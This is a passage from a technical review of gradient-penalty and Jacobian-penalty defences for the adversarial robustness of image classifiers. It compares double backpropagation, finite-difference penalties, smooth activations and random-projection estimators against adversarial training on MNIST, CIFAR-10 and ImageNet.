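Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used double backpropagation as a defence, penalising the squared l2 norm of the cross-entropy's input gradient. They trained a small convolutional network on each of MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and notMNIST (images of letters). They compared it with an undefended network, FGSM adversarial training at ε = 0.3, and *defensive distillation*, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first.

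They used FGSM and three attacks that aim for a chosen wrong label. TGSM is a targeted version of FGSM, iterated TGSM applies it repeatedly in small steps, and JSMA changes a few pixels at a time until the network predicts the chosen label. For FGSM and TGSM, they plotted accuracy against ε for every pairing of the network used to generate the adversarial examples and the network tested on them.

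The penalized networks resisted adversarial examples made against the other networks well. FGSM training was sometimes slightly better up to ε = 0.3, the perturbation size used in training, and the penalty was generally better above that. The penalized networks did worse on examples made against themselves, and Ross and Doshi-Velez concede that they seem vulnerable to such *white-box* attacks, in which the attacker has the weights. On SVHN, training with both the penalty and FGSM examples did best against white-box attacks. Each batch took slightly more than twice as long with the penalty as with ordinary training, and about three times as long with FGSM training.

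They did not run PGD with random starts or the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the logits instead of the cross-entropy. They ran iterated TGSM, which takes several steps, and JSMA, but reported no accuracy for either because, they said, many of the altered images had come to look like their target class. Their claim that the penalty gives at least as much robustness as adversarial training therefore rests on single-step attacks, many of them made against other models.

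They tested the resemblance to the target class by showing eleven people 30 altered images each, all of which had fooled a network. On MNIST, people picked the attacker's target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the images made against the penalized network, 2.0% of those made against the undefended network, and none of those made against the distilled network. On SVHN the shares were 46.3%, 40.0% and 1.7%. People also judged more of the penalized network's mistakes reasonable, but the p-values for the difference from the undefended network were 0.07 and 0.08. The input gradients of penalized networks looked smoother and closer to the shapes of the digits. I would treat the interpretability finding as suggestive because the study was small, left out adversarially trained networks, and used a variant of the penalty and shorter training than the accuracy tests.

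*Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2018) tests a network with a penalty on its cross-entropy gradient against FGSM and two multi-step attacks, Carlini–Wagner and BIM, which is PGD without the random start. On MNIST at ε = 0.2, the penalized network kept 60.4% accuracy under FGSM and 19.9% under BIM. At ε = 0.3, it kept 18.3% under FGSM and 0.0% under either multi-step attack. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3/255, it kept 19.1% under FGSM and 2.6% under BIM. Yu and colleagues were promoting a rival penalty and may not have tuned this one well, but poor tuning does not explain why the same network is so much more accurate under FGSM than under BIM.

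### Replacing the derivative with a difference of losses

Finlay and Oberman wanted a penalty that would scale to ImageNet, and they considered double backpropagation too slow for that. Where DataGrad takes the difference of two weight gradients, they take the difference of two losses. Let d be the input gradient divided by its own length, or zero if the gradient is zero. Along this direction the loss rises at the rate ‖g‖₂, so for a small step h

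$$\|g\|_2^2\approx\left(\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

The trainer computes g, treats d as a constant, runs x + hd through the network and differentiates the right-hand side with respect to the weights. No second derivative appears:

```
    g        = grad(sum(loss), x)
    d        = g / length of g, or 0 where g is 0;  treat d as a constant
    far_loss = cross_entropy(network(x + h * d), y)
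    penalty  = ((far_loss - loss) / h) ** 2
```

Finlay and Oberman measured a speed-up from using finite differences instead of double backpropagation of about 10% on networks sized for MNIST and about 50% on CIFAR-10 networks. The speed-up probably comes from how libraries handle second-order operations, which some libraries did not fully support at the time, as Ross and Doshi-Velez also complained. It does not come from using fewer passes, since a straightforward finite-difference implementation needs five (forward and backward at x to get d, forward at x + hd, then backward from both losses), against about four for double backpropagation.

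To defend against l-infinity attacks, they set d = sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of input coordinates. The quotient then approximates ‖g‖₁/√N, so on CIFAR-10, where N = 3,072, a penalty of strength λ weights the squared l1 norm by only λ/3,072. Their algorithm multiplies the squared quotient by λ, but their written objective uses λ/2. Values of λ from different papers have to be corrected for such factors before they can be compared.

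### The step size h

A finite difference is an approximation, but here its error can help. For a smooth loss, the quotient equals ‖g‖₂ plus about h/2 times the curvature of the loss along d. Minimizing the squared quotient therefore discourages losses that are flat at the image and bend upward just beyond it, which an exact penalty at x cannot detect. The logistic example shows the effect, with the original weights and with the same weights multiplied by five:

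| Weights | Exact squared norm | Finite difference, h = 0.01 | Finite difference, h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 0.362 | 0.368 | 0.777 |
| (10, −5) | 0.0056 | 0.0063 | 4.20 |

The exact penalty falls by a factor of 65 when the weights grow. With a step of h = 0.5, the approximate penalty rises instead, because the step crosses the decision boundary into the region where the loss is high. With h = 0.01, it closely tracks the exact penalty.

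Finlay and Oberman used h = 0.01, a fiftieth of the customary l2 radius of 0.5. In the l1 version, this step moves each colour value by about 0.05/255 if pixels run from 0 to 1, while the attacks go up to 8/255. The penalty therefore responds to a neighbourhood of the input, but a tiny one. Their training still reduced the *linearization gap*, the largest estimated amount by which the loss exceeds its first-order prediction. On CIFAR-10, at an l2 distance of 0.5, the gap was 1.80 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the network with the strong l2 penalty, the same as after adversarial training at 8/255. They trained no network with the exact penalty, so it is unclear how much of the reduction comes from the step h and how much from small gradients alone.

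### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The experiments date from 2019, before AutoAttack. Finlay and Oberman attacked 1,000 random images per dataset with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, and two attacks that depend less on the local gradient, and kept the closest adversarial example found for each image. For CIFAR-10 they trained a ResNeXt-34 on one GPU. The attacks in the table are in l-infinity, and the accuracies are 100 minus the reported error rates.

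| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy at 2/255 (%) | Accuracy at 8/255 (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64 | 29.18 | 1.06 | 2.06 |
| Squared l1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55 | 75.08 | 29.59 | 5.22 |
| Squared l1 penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98 | 81.53 | 41.31 | 5.15 |
| Seven-step PGD training, 2/255 | 93.83 | 83.20 | 46.10 | 10.82 |
| Seven-step PGD training, 8/255 | 83.67 | 77.14 | 53.98 | 12.10 |

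Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about five points. That fits the comparison with the network trained at 2/255, but the network trained at 8/255 is 12.7 points ahead at 8/255 and 7.3 points behind in clean accuracy. Training at 2/255 also beats the stronger penalty in all three accuracy columns. The penalty's clear advantage is that it takes less than half as long to train.

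The network trained with the strong squared l2 penalty was slightly more robust to l2 attacks than the adversarially trained networks. Fooling it took an average perturbation of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the network adversarially trained at 8/255. But the adversarially trained networks were trained against l-infinity attacks, so this result doesn't compare the penalty with l2 adversarial training. The penalized network also had only 79.69% clean accuracy.

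Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the squared l2 penalty in about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, which they describe as 50% more than ordinary training. Their table gives 20.30 hours for ordinary training and 32.60 and 33.87 for the two penalized networks, an increase of 61% to 67%. They measured *top-5 accuracy*, which counts an image as correct if the true class is among the five highest-scoring ones. With λ = 1, top-5 accuracy under attacks of 2/255 rose from 9.79% to 47.21%, while clean top-5 accuracy fell from 93.06% to 89.74%. Under attacks of 8/255, it was 4.07%. They trained no ImageNet network adversarially because it would have taken too long, so these figures show that the penalty is feasible at this scale but not how it compares with adversarial training.

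### Choosing what to penalize, and where

These methods differ in which derivative they penalize, in which norm, and at which point:

| Work | Derivative of | Norm | Where | Weight gradient from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drucker and Le Cun | loss | squared l2 | clean input | formulas worked out by hand |
| Ororbia and colleagues | loss | l1 or squared l2 | clean input | difference of weight gradients |
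| Ross and Doshi-Velez | loss | squared l2 | clean input | double backpropagation |
| Finlay and Oberman | loss | squared l1 or squared l2 | clean input and a point at distance h | difference of losses |
| Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* | each output | l1 | clean and FGSM inputs | double backpropagation |

A penalty on the loss gradient weakens on images that the network classifies confidently. Yu and colleagues penalize the gradient of the difference between the largest wrong logit and the correct logit. This gradient does not shrink as confidence grows, and computing it still takes one backward pass. In their CIFAR-10 test with perturbations of 3/255, a network trained with this penalty kept 50.1% accuracy under the BIM attack, compared with 2.6% for one trained with the penalty on the cross-entropy gradient.

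Seck and colleagues penalize the gradient of every output separately. By Etmann's count, this takes 309 weight multiplications for ten layers and ten classes, about sixteen times as many as an ordinary training step. In a ReLU network, a penalty on logit gradients has zero gradient with respect to the biases, while a penalty on the loss gradient depends on them only through the softmax.

Ross and Doshi-Velez tried replacing the true label in the penalized loss with equal weight on all classes. This gave slightly lower accuracy under FGSM and sometimes made training unstable. Varga and colleagues got their best clean accuracy on MNIST by penalizing the loss gradient, and on a reduced CIFAR-10 training set by penalizing the gradient of a random combination of logits.

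In Ororbia and colleagues' MNIST tests, the l1 penalty did far better than the squared l2 penalty. On FGSM examples of size 0.1 made against an undefended network, the l1 version kept 94.27% accuracy and the squared l2 version kept 17.61%, both at λ = 0.01 and φ = 0.1. But the l1 penalty is stronger at the same λ, because the l1 norm of a gradient with many small entries is far larger than its squared l2 norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues matched the scales and found almost no difference between l1 and l2.

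**Clean or perturbed points.** Seck and colleagues first penalized the input gradient only at clean MNIST images. Under FGSM at ε = 0.3, their three networks had 45%, 6% and 30% accuracy at the strongest setting, which they called clearly not enough. They then proposed also penalizing the gradient at the FGSM example, arguing that if the outputs are flat at two nearby points, they must be almost constant in between. This does not follow, since a function can be flat at two points and still rise and fall between them.

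To save time, their experiments combining the penalty with FGSM training penalized only the gradient of the sum of all outputs. If the outputs are logits, their sum doesn't affect classification, because adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the prediction nor the cross-entropy. A network could make the penalty zero by subtracting its average logit from each logit. If the outputs are probabilities, they always sum to one, so the penalty is always zero. At ε = 0.3, accuracy under FGSM rose by 1.9 and 1.1 points for two of the networks and fell by 0.9 for the other, with standard deviations of up to 1.1. These experiments therefore give almost no evidence on whether penalizing each output at perturbed points improves adversarial training.

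## Why smooth activations matter for gradient penalties

Double backpropagation leaves out part of the derivative in networks that use ReLU, for years the default activation function. An activation function is the nonlinear function a neuron applies to its weighted sum. ReLU returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within each region of the input space, every neuron stays either on or off, so the logits are a linear function of the input. The Jacobian is therefore constant within a region and jumps at the boundary. The input gradient of the loss can change within a region, but only because the softmax probabilities change. A weight update changes the slopes within regions and also moves the boundaries, but double backpropagation accounts only for the change in slopes.

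### One neuron

Take a single neuron with output σ(wx + b), where σ is the activation function, w = 2 and the input is x = 1. Its slope in x is w·σ′(wx + b), and the penalty is the square of that slope. If σ is a ReLU and b = −1.9, the weighted sum is 0.1, so the neuron is on, the slope is 2 and the penalty is 4. The derivative of the penalty is 4 with respect to w and 0 with respect to b, so gradient descent on the penalty would shrink w and leave b unchanged. But lowering b by slightly more than 0.1 would turn the neuron off at this input and reduce the penalty to zero.

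With b = −2.1, the neuron is already off, and the penalty and both its derivatives are zero. An attacker who raises x by more than 0.05 still reaches the region where the slope is 2. If training on other images raises b by slightly more than 0.1, the penalty at x = 1 jumps from 0 to 4, which could not be predicted from its derivatives.

Smooth activations replace ReLU's corner with a bend. *Softplus* is log(1 + e^u), where u is the weighted sum. *SiLU* is u times the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and *GELU* is u times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u. A version of softplus with a sharpness setting α, log(1 + e^(αu))/α, approaches ReLU as α grows. For the same neuron, they give:

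| Activation | Penalty at b = −1.9 | Its derivative in b | Penalty at b = −2.1 | Its derivative in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Softplus | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| SiLU | 1.21 | 2.19 | 0.81 | 1.79 |
| GELU | 1.34 | 3.66 | 0.71 | 2.66 |
| Softplus, α = 10 | 2.14 | 11.50 | 0.29 | 4.23 |

All four smooth functions give a derivative that tells the trainer to lower b.

Etmann gives the general formula. Let η be the derivative of the penalty with respect to a neuron's weighted sum z. Then

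$$\eta=\sigma''(z)\,h\,\xi+\sigma'(z)\,\gamma$$

Here ξ is the derivative that reaches the neuron's output in the backward pass, h is the signal that reaches the neuron when we backpropagate through that pass, and γ is the derivative of the penalty with respect to the neuron's output, which comes from the later layers. For a ReLU, σ″ is zero except at the corner, so the first term vanishes. Only that term reflects whether a neuron is about to switch.

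### Does averaging over a batch repair it?

Etmann argues that the jumps matter less in practice because training minimizes the average penalty over a batch. In an experiment with a small ReLU network fitted to a sine curve, averaging over 256 points made the jagged derivatives almost smooth.

Averaging over inputs smooths the derivatives that backpropagation computes, but it does not restore the missing term. Suppose the inputs to the neuron above are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and b = −2. The neuron is on for half of them, so the average penalty is 2. Raising b by 0.1 moves the boundary so that the neuron is on for more inputs, which raises the average to 2.1. The true derivative in b is therefore 1, but backpropagation gives 0 for every input and so 0 for a batch of any size.

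A finite difference can recover the missing term. If the penalty compares the neuron's output at x and at x + 0.01, the two points lie on opposite sides of the boundary for 0.5% of the inputs. The derivative in b averages 200 for those inputs, which gives the correct average of 1 over all inputs. The estimate is noisy because so few inputs contribute, but it is unbiased. This may help explain how Finlay and Oberman, who penalized a difference of losses, got substantial robustness on CIFAR-10 from a ResNeXt, which normally uses ReLU.

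### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used plain double backpropagation on a Swin Transformer, which uses GELU. Their objective is the first-order one from the derivation above, with adjustable weights:

$$0.8\;\ell(x)+1.2\;\frac{\epsilon}{0.225}\;\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_1,\qquad \epsilon=\frac{4}{255}$$

Dividing ε by 0.225, the standard deviation by which ImageNet pipelines divide colour values, converts it to the scale of the network's input. Relative to the clean loss, the penalty has 1.5 times the weight that the first-order derivation gives for an attack of 4/255, so the objective approximates training against attacks of 6/255.

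Training started from a network that already classified ImageNet well and ran for 100 epochs. The recipe came from the strongest adversarially trained ImageNet models of the time, with heavy image augmentation, weight averaging and AdamW, an optimizer that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. The penalty runs used half the recipe's learning rate, 0.000625, started the warm-up at 0.00001 and raised the penalty weight linearly over the first five epochs.

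With a non-adaptive optimizer or too high a learning rate, performance crashed even on smooth networks whenever the penalty was strong enough to compete with adversarial training. The input gradients of an ordinary Swin-B, the base-sized version, have an average l1 norm of 3,892, about a hundred times that of an adversarially trained one, so the penalty changes drastically in the first epochs. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity to the optimizer and learning rate may be another reason why earlier attempts had disappointing results.

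The table gives accuracy in percent, under AutoAttack in the columns with an attack size:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Passes per batch | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2 | 0.75 |
| l1 gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 5 | 1.85 |
| Three-step PGD training, 4/255 | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 8 | 2.94 |

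The penalty reaches 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the time, with slightly higher clean accuracy. Etmann counts about four passes for this kind of penalty, but the measured time is 2.5 times that of ordinary training, which is closer to five passes because ordinary training takes two.

Small gradients can mislead an attack, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked for gradient masking. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks fooled the network on only 0.02% more images, and adding two attacks fooled it on 0.08% more. The penalized network had 63.59% accuracy on adversarial examples made against the adversarially trained network, compared with 54% on PGD examples made against the penalized network itself. With gradient masking, one would expect the transferred examples to lower accuracy more than the direct ones. Accuracy also fell smoothly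 to zero as the attack grew.

This evidence is strong but covers a narrow range of settings. The ImageNet experiments used the penalty on only one transformer, Swin-B, and on ResNet-50s trained for half as long. All of them started from pretrained weights and considered only l-infinity attacks. The comparison with adversarial training is fair because both methods had the same pretrained start, but it does not show how well the penalty would work from random weights, where there is no accurate classifier to preserve.

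They also ran a smaller test on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the penalty reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.74% clean accuracy, while three-step PGD training reached 42.05% and 69.81%. The training recipe was weak, since ordinary training reached only 89.38% clean accuracy with it. The wider adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had higher AutoAttack and clean accuracy than either.

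### Swapping the activation in a ResNet-50

To find out whether smoothness was the reason for their success, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced every ReLU with a GELU or a SiLU. This reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they retrained the network for three epochs, and gave the ReLU version the same three epochs for fairness. They then trained copies of all three for 50 epochs, either with the penalty or with three-step PGD. They held the batch-normalization statistics fixed throughout, so that the activation was the only difference. AutoAttack at 4/255 gave:

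| Activation | Penalty: clean (%) | Penalty: robust (%) | PGD training: clean (%) | PGD training: robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raises robust accuracy by 23 points with the gradient penalty and by one point with adversarial training. The ReLU network's clean accuracy also collapsed under the penalty. A network that masks its gradients would normally keep its clean accuracy, so the ReLU network seems to have failed to minimize the objective. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues similarly argue that the gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable, so gradient descent on a gradient penalty is not guaranteed to make progress.

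The experiment supports that explanation but does not isolate the missing σ″ term as the cause. It also tested only one penalty strength, at which the ReLU network fails completely while GELU networks come within three points of adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman's results suggest that a weaker penalty might train a ReLU network to some intermediate robustness.

### Smooth activations in adversarial training

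Adversarial training also works better with smooth activations, though the improvement varies widely. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with one-step PGD at 4/255 and tested them with 200-step PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack. One of its experiments kept ReLU in every forward pass and changed only the backward pass, which used the derivative of softplus (α = 10).

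| Where the smooth derivative is used | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| Computing the attack | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| Updating the weights | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| Both | 68.9 | 36.9 |

Improving the weight updates helped more than strengthening the attacks. Extra computation was less effective. A second attack step added 0.6 points of robustness, and doubling the training time added 2.6 points of clean accuracy but reduced robustness by 1.8 points. Using the smooth function in the forward pass as well raised robust accuracy to 38.7% with softplus and 42.3% with SiLU, at 69.7% clean accuracy.

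The 9.3-point gain from SiLU is much larger than the 1.8 points that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured for the same change. The two experiments differ in the number of attack steps during training, the optimizer, the starting weights and the final attack, so it is unclear which of these explains the gap.

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, argue that an activation's amount of curvature matters, not just its smoothness. They built a family of activations whose largest value of σ″ they could set, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks with three methods, and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose until the maximum reached about 4, peaked between 4 and 10, and then fell. When the maximum was below 15, the three activation shapes they tried gave nearly the same robust accuracy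 at each maximum, so the maximum mattered more than the shape.

| Activation (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Largest σ″ | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23 | 51.37 |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88 | 51.69 |
| Swish (the same function as SiLU) | 0.5 | 82.53 | 48.08 |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39 | 43.11 |
| Best of the tunable family | 7 | 87.24 | 54.79 |

SiLU, the best activation in Xie and colleagues' experiment, does worse than ReLU here, so smooth activations do not always help adversarial training. The evidence for an optimum between 4 and 10 comes from only one training run per setting, although the same range appeared with two architectures and on both datasets.

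Their explanation is that activations with too much or too little curvature make the loss sharper as a function of the weights, which other work links to poor generalization. They measured this sharpness in networks after ordinary training, so the link to robustness is indirect. It also concerns curvature in the weights, whereas a sensitivity penalty concerns the input. The optimum may not carry over to gradient penalties either, because their derivative contains σ″ directly. GELU and SiLU are far below the range of 4 to 10, and the penalty already works with them. With a very sharp activation, the σ″ term would be present only for the few neurons whose weighted sum is close to zero, which is similar to the problem with ReLU.

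### What the penalty still lacks

On the Swin Transformer, the gradient penalty trails adversarial training by 0.42 points at an attack size of 1/255, 1.18 points at 2/255 and 4.54 points at 4/255. The gaps at the smaller sizes might be larger if the adversarially trained model had also been trained at those sizes. Beyond 4/255, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used 100-step PGD because AutoAttack was too slow for so many attack sizes. The gap kept widening but stayed under ten points up to 32/255.

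A stronger penalty recovers a little of this. They weighted the clean loss by 2 − λ and the penalty by λ, and continued training the original model for 30 epochs for each value of λ. Raising λ from 1.2 to 1.4 increased AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48%, the highest they found, and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. By the first-order argument, λ = 1.4 corresponds to an attack of about 9/255, more than twice the size of the test attack, so overweighting the penalty seems a poor way to compensate for curvature.

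At clean validation images, the loss surfaces of the penalized and adversarially trained models are almost equally flat. Both models have an average l2 gradient norm of 0.31. The average size of the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian is 0.79 for the penalized model and 0.75 for the adversarially trained one, compared with about a million for the ordinary model. But when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved 1,000 images step by step towards their adversarial versions, the curvature of the penalized model rose sharply just beyond the clean image, and its gradient and loss then rose above those of the adversarially trained model. They suggest that the penalized model overfits to clean images by learning to be flat exactly there.

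If so, applying the penalty at other points should help, and it does, slightly. Ten more epochs with the penalty computed at images with added Gaussian noise raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%. One epoch with the penalty at PGD examples, starting from the adversarially trained model, gave 56.49%, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training alone. The second variant no longer saves computation, because it needs the attack again.

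The gradient penalty avoids one failure of single-step adversarial training. A Swin Transformer trained on FGSM examples from random starting points, the method of Wong and colleagues, became almost as robust as the penalized model, but its robustness collapsed after epoch 43. At epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.78% under 100-step PGD. The penalized model did not collapse in 100 epochs, although the two objectives agree to first order. A likely reason is that FGSM training only requires a low loss at one point some distance from the image, which is possible even when the loss is strongly curved, while the penalty acts on the slope at the image itself.

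### Training gradients to follow image edges

The input gradients of robust models look like the input image, while those of ordinary models look like noise. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this as the correlation between gradient size and the strength of the image's edges at each pixel, both on a log scale. It was −0.44 for the ordinary Swin Transformer and +0.57 for both robust ones.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, had already asked whether such gradients could cause robustness as well as result from it. They added a loss term that encourages the gradient of each class score to point in a chosen direction, measured by cosine similarity, which ignores the gradient's length. They tried two kinds of direction: the difference between the image and a typical image of the class, and gradients from a diffusion model, a type of image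 generator. They trained only on unaltered images and report robustness comparable to adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that the benefit was small on TinyImageNet, which is larger than the other small benchmarks in common use.

Their own version uses the edges of the image as the target. For each image, they sample one class, favouring classes with higher predicted probability, and train the gradient of that class's logit to align with a map of edge strength. After 128 epochs on ImageNet, the Swin Transformer had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The accuracy under attack is 62% of what adversarial training achieves, even though the added term does not explicitly penalize the size of the gradient.

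They conclude that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because changing a gradient's direction during training can also change its size. Training failed entirely when they aligned the gradient of the loss instead of a logit. Aligning the absolute size of the gradient at each pixel did train and concentrated the gradients on edges, but it gave no robustness, because the gradient's sign could still flip from one pixel to the next. The successful target is positive everywhere, which prevents this flipping, so the gradient's spatial smoothness may account for much of the 35%, and its position on the edges for less.

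## Jacobian penalties and their random-projection estimators

The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a product of two factors:

$$\nabla_x\ell(x)=J^{\top}(p-y)$$

J is the Jacobian of the logits, with one row per class and one column per input coordinate. The vector p holds the predicted probabilities, and y is the one-hot label vector. Varga and colleagues prove the identity with the chain rule. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is p − y, and multiplying this by Jᵀ gives the gradient with respect to the input. A penalty on the loss gradient therefore constrains only one weighted combination of the Jacobian's rows, while a *Jacobian penalty* constrains every row, whatever the label and the model's confidence.

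Suppose a three-class model has a Jacobian with perpendicular rows of length 10, and gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and the other two 0.005 each. Then p − y is (−0.01, 0.005, 0.005), and the loss gradient has length about 0.12. A penalty on the loss gradient has almost nothing left to reduce, although each logit still changes by 10 per unit of distance along its own row. In the earlier logistic example, multiplying the weights by five cut the loss gradient almost to zero. The Jacobian in that example is the weight vector, so the same change raised its squared length from 5 to 125.

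Jacobian penalties have the opposite loophole. Dividing every logit by ten divides J by ten and moves no decision boundary. To first order, the l2 distance from x to the boundary between the correct class y and another class c is

$$\frac{z_y-z_c}{\|J_y-J_c\|_2}$$

where J_y and J_c are rows of J. A small Jacobian makes the denominator small, but the model is robust only if the numerator stays large. The cross-entropy on the clean images has to keep it large, since that loss rises when the logits shrink. The formula also shows that only differences between rows matter, which is why the cross-Lipschitz penalty acts on those differences directly.

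### The Frobenius norm and the spectral norm

Most Jacobian penalties use the squared *Frobenius norm*, the sum of the squares of all the entries of J. The worst-case quantity for an l2 attacker is the *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which J can stretch a perturbation. Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of J, its stretching factors along perpendicular directions. Then

$$\|J\|_2^2=\sigma_1^2\;\le\;\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots=\|J\|_F^2\;\le\;C\,\sigma_1^2$$

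The last step holds because J has C rows and therefore at most C non-zero singular values. To first order, an l2 perturbation of length ε changes the logits by at most ε‖J‖_F. For J = diag(3, 1), the spectral norm is 3 and the Frobenius norm is √10, or about 3.16. The Frobenius norm can be up to about 3.2 times the spectral norm with ten classes, and up to about 32 times with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

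Varga and colleagues use the Frobenius norm as a stand-in for the spectral norm, which they consider infeasible to compute during training. The two norms are within a constant factor of each other, but they caution that the same is true of l1 and l2 penalties on weights, which produce very different models. For a linear classifier, J is the weight matrix, so the Frobenius penalty is ordinary weight decay.

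The exact penalty needs one backward pass per class, and training then requires differentiating through all of those passes to get the weight gradient. Hoffman and colleagues describe how this computation limited the method's use. Gu and Rigazio proposed the full Jacobian penalty as a defence in 2014 but thought it required too much computation, so they penalized each layer's Jacobian instead. Sokolić and colleagues implemented the exact version in 2017 but returned to the layer-wise approximation for tasks with many classes.

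### Estimating the norm from one backward pass

Automatic differentiation cannot produce all of J in one backward pass, but it can produce vJ for any row vector v with C entries, because vJ is the input gradient of the single number v·z. Let v be a random vector of length one, uniform over all directions. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|vJ\|^2=\mathbb{E}\big[vJJ^{\top}v^{\top}\big]=\mathrm{Tr}\big(JJ^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}[v^{\top}v]\big)=\frac1C\,\mathrm{Tr}(JJ^{\top})=\frac1C\,\|J\|_F^2$$

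The third step uses the fact that the average of vᵀv is the identity matrix divided by C. Each off-diagonal entry is the average of v_i·v_j, which is zero because flipping the sign of v_i leaves the distribution unchanged. The diagonal entries are equal by symmetry and sum to one because v has length one. Multiplying by C gives ‖J‖_F² = C·E‖vJ‖².

In code, this takes one more line than the loss-gradient penalty:

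```
v       = random normal numbers, one per class, for each image
v       = v / length of v
vJ      = grad(sum(v * logits), x), keeping the graph
penalty = C * sum of vJ * vJ over each image
```

Hoffman and colleagues add the batch average of this penalty to the loss with a weight of λ/2. Their algorithm includes the factor C, but their formula for averaging several projections omits it, which would change the penalty's strength tenfold on a ten-class dataset.

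The estimator is a case of Hutchinson's 1989 trace estimator, which approximates the trace of a matrix A, here JJᵀ, by averaging vAvᵀ over random vectors v. Two years before Hoffman and colleagues' paper, Varga and colleagues proved the general result for Jacobians, that any random v works if the average of vᵀv is the identity matrix. For example, v can be a vector of independent standard normal numbers, a vector of random signs, or a vector that selects one logit at random and scales it by √C.

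### How noisy one projection is

For J = diag(3, 1) and v = (cos θ, sin θ), vJ is (3 cos θ, sin θ) and the estimate is 2(9 cos²θ + sin²θ) = 2 + 16 cos²θ. The exact value is 10. A single draw can give anything from 2, when v lies along the axis of the logit with the smaller slope, to 18, when it lies along the other axis.

The noise depends on how one draws v. The table gives the standard deviation of a single estimate for diag(3, 1) and for the same matrix after a 45-degree rotation of the logits, which leaves the exact value at 10.

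| Random vector v | J = diag(3, 1) | Rotated logits |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform direction, length one | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Random signs | 0 | 8.0 |
| One random logit, scaled by √2 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Independent normal numbers | 12.8 | 12.8 |

Random-sign vectors give an exact estimate when the rows of J are perpendicular, and picking a single logit at random gives one when the rows have equal length. A uniformly random direction is never exact here, but its noise does not depend on how the logits are oriented and is less than half that of Gaussian vectors. Varga and colleagues saw no difference in practice between Gaussian vectors and vectors scaled to length one.

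Hoffman and colleagues calculate the estimator's variance for any Jacobian. Relative to the squared exact value, the variance is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2). It reaches this maximum when the Jacobian has a single non-zero singular value, and it is zero when all C singular values are equal. With ten classes, the standard deviation of one draw can reach 122% of the exact value, so the estimate for a single image can be very unreliable.

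However, training needs only the average over a batch. Hoffman and colleagues draw a separate v for each image, so the errors are independent and partly cancel. With 100 images of similar sensitivity, the worst-case error falls to about 12%. If the whole batch shared one v, the errors would cancel less, because images with similar Jacobians would have errors in the same direction. The estimate is also unbiased, and v does not depend on the weights, so on average the estimate has the same weight gradient as the exact penalty. The remaining error adds to the sampling noise already present in stochastic gradient descent.

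To check this, Hoffman and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with batches of 100, using the exact penalty, one projection and three projections. The curves for test accuracy and the Jacobian norm were almost the same in all three cases. They did not repeat the comparison on ImageNet. With one projection, training took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training on MNIST and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which fits Etmann's count of four passes instead of two.

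### Clean accuracy and robustness

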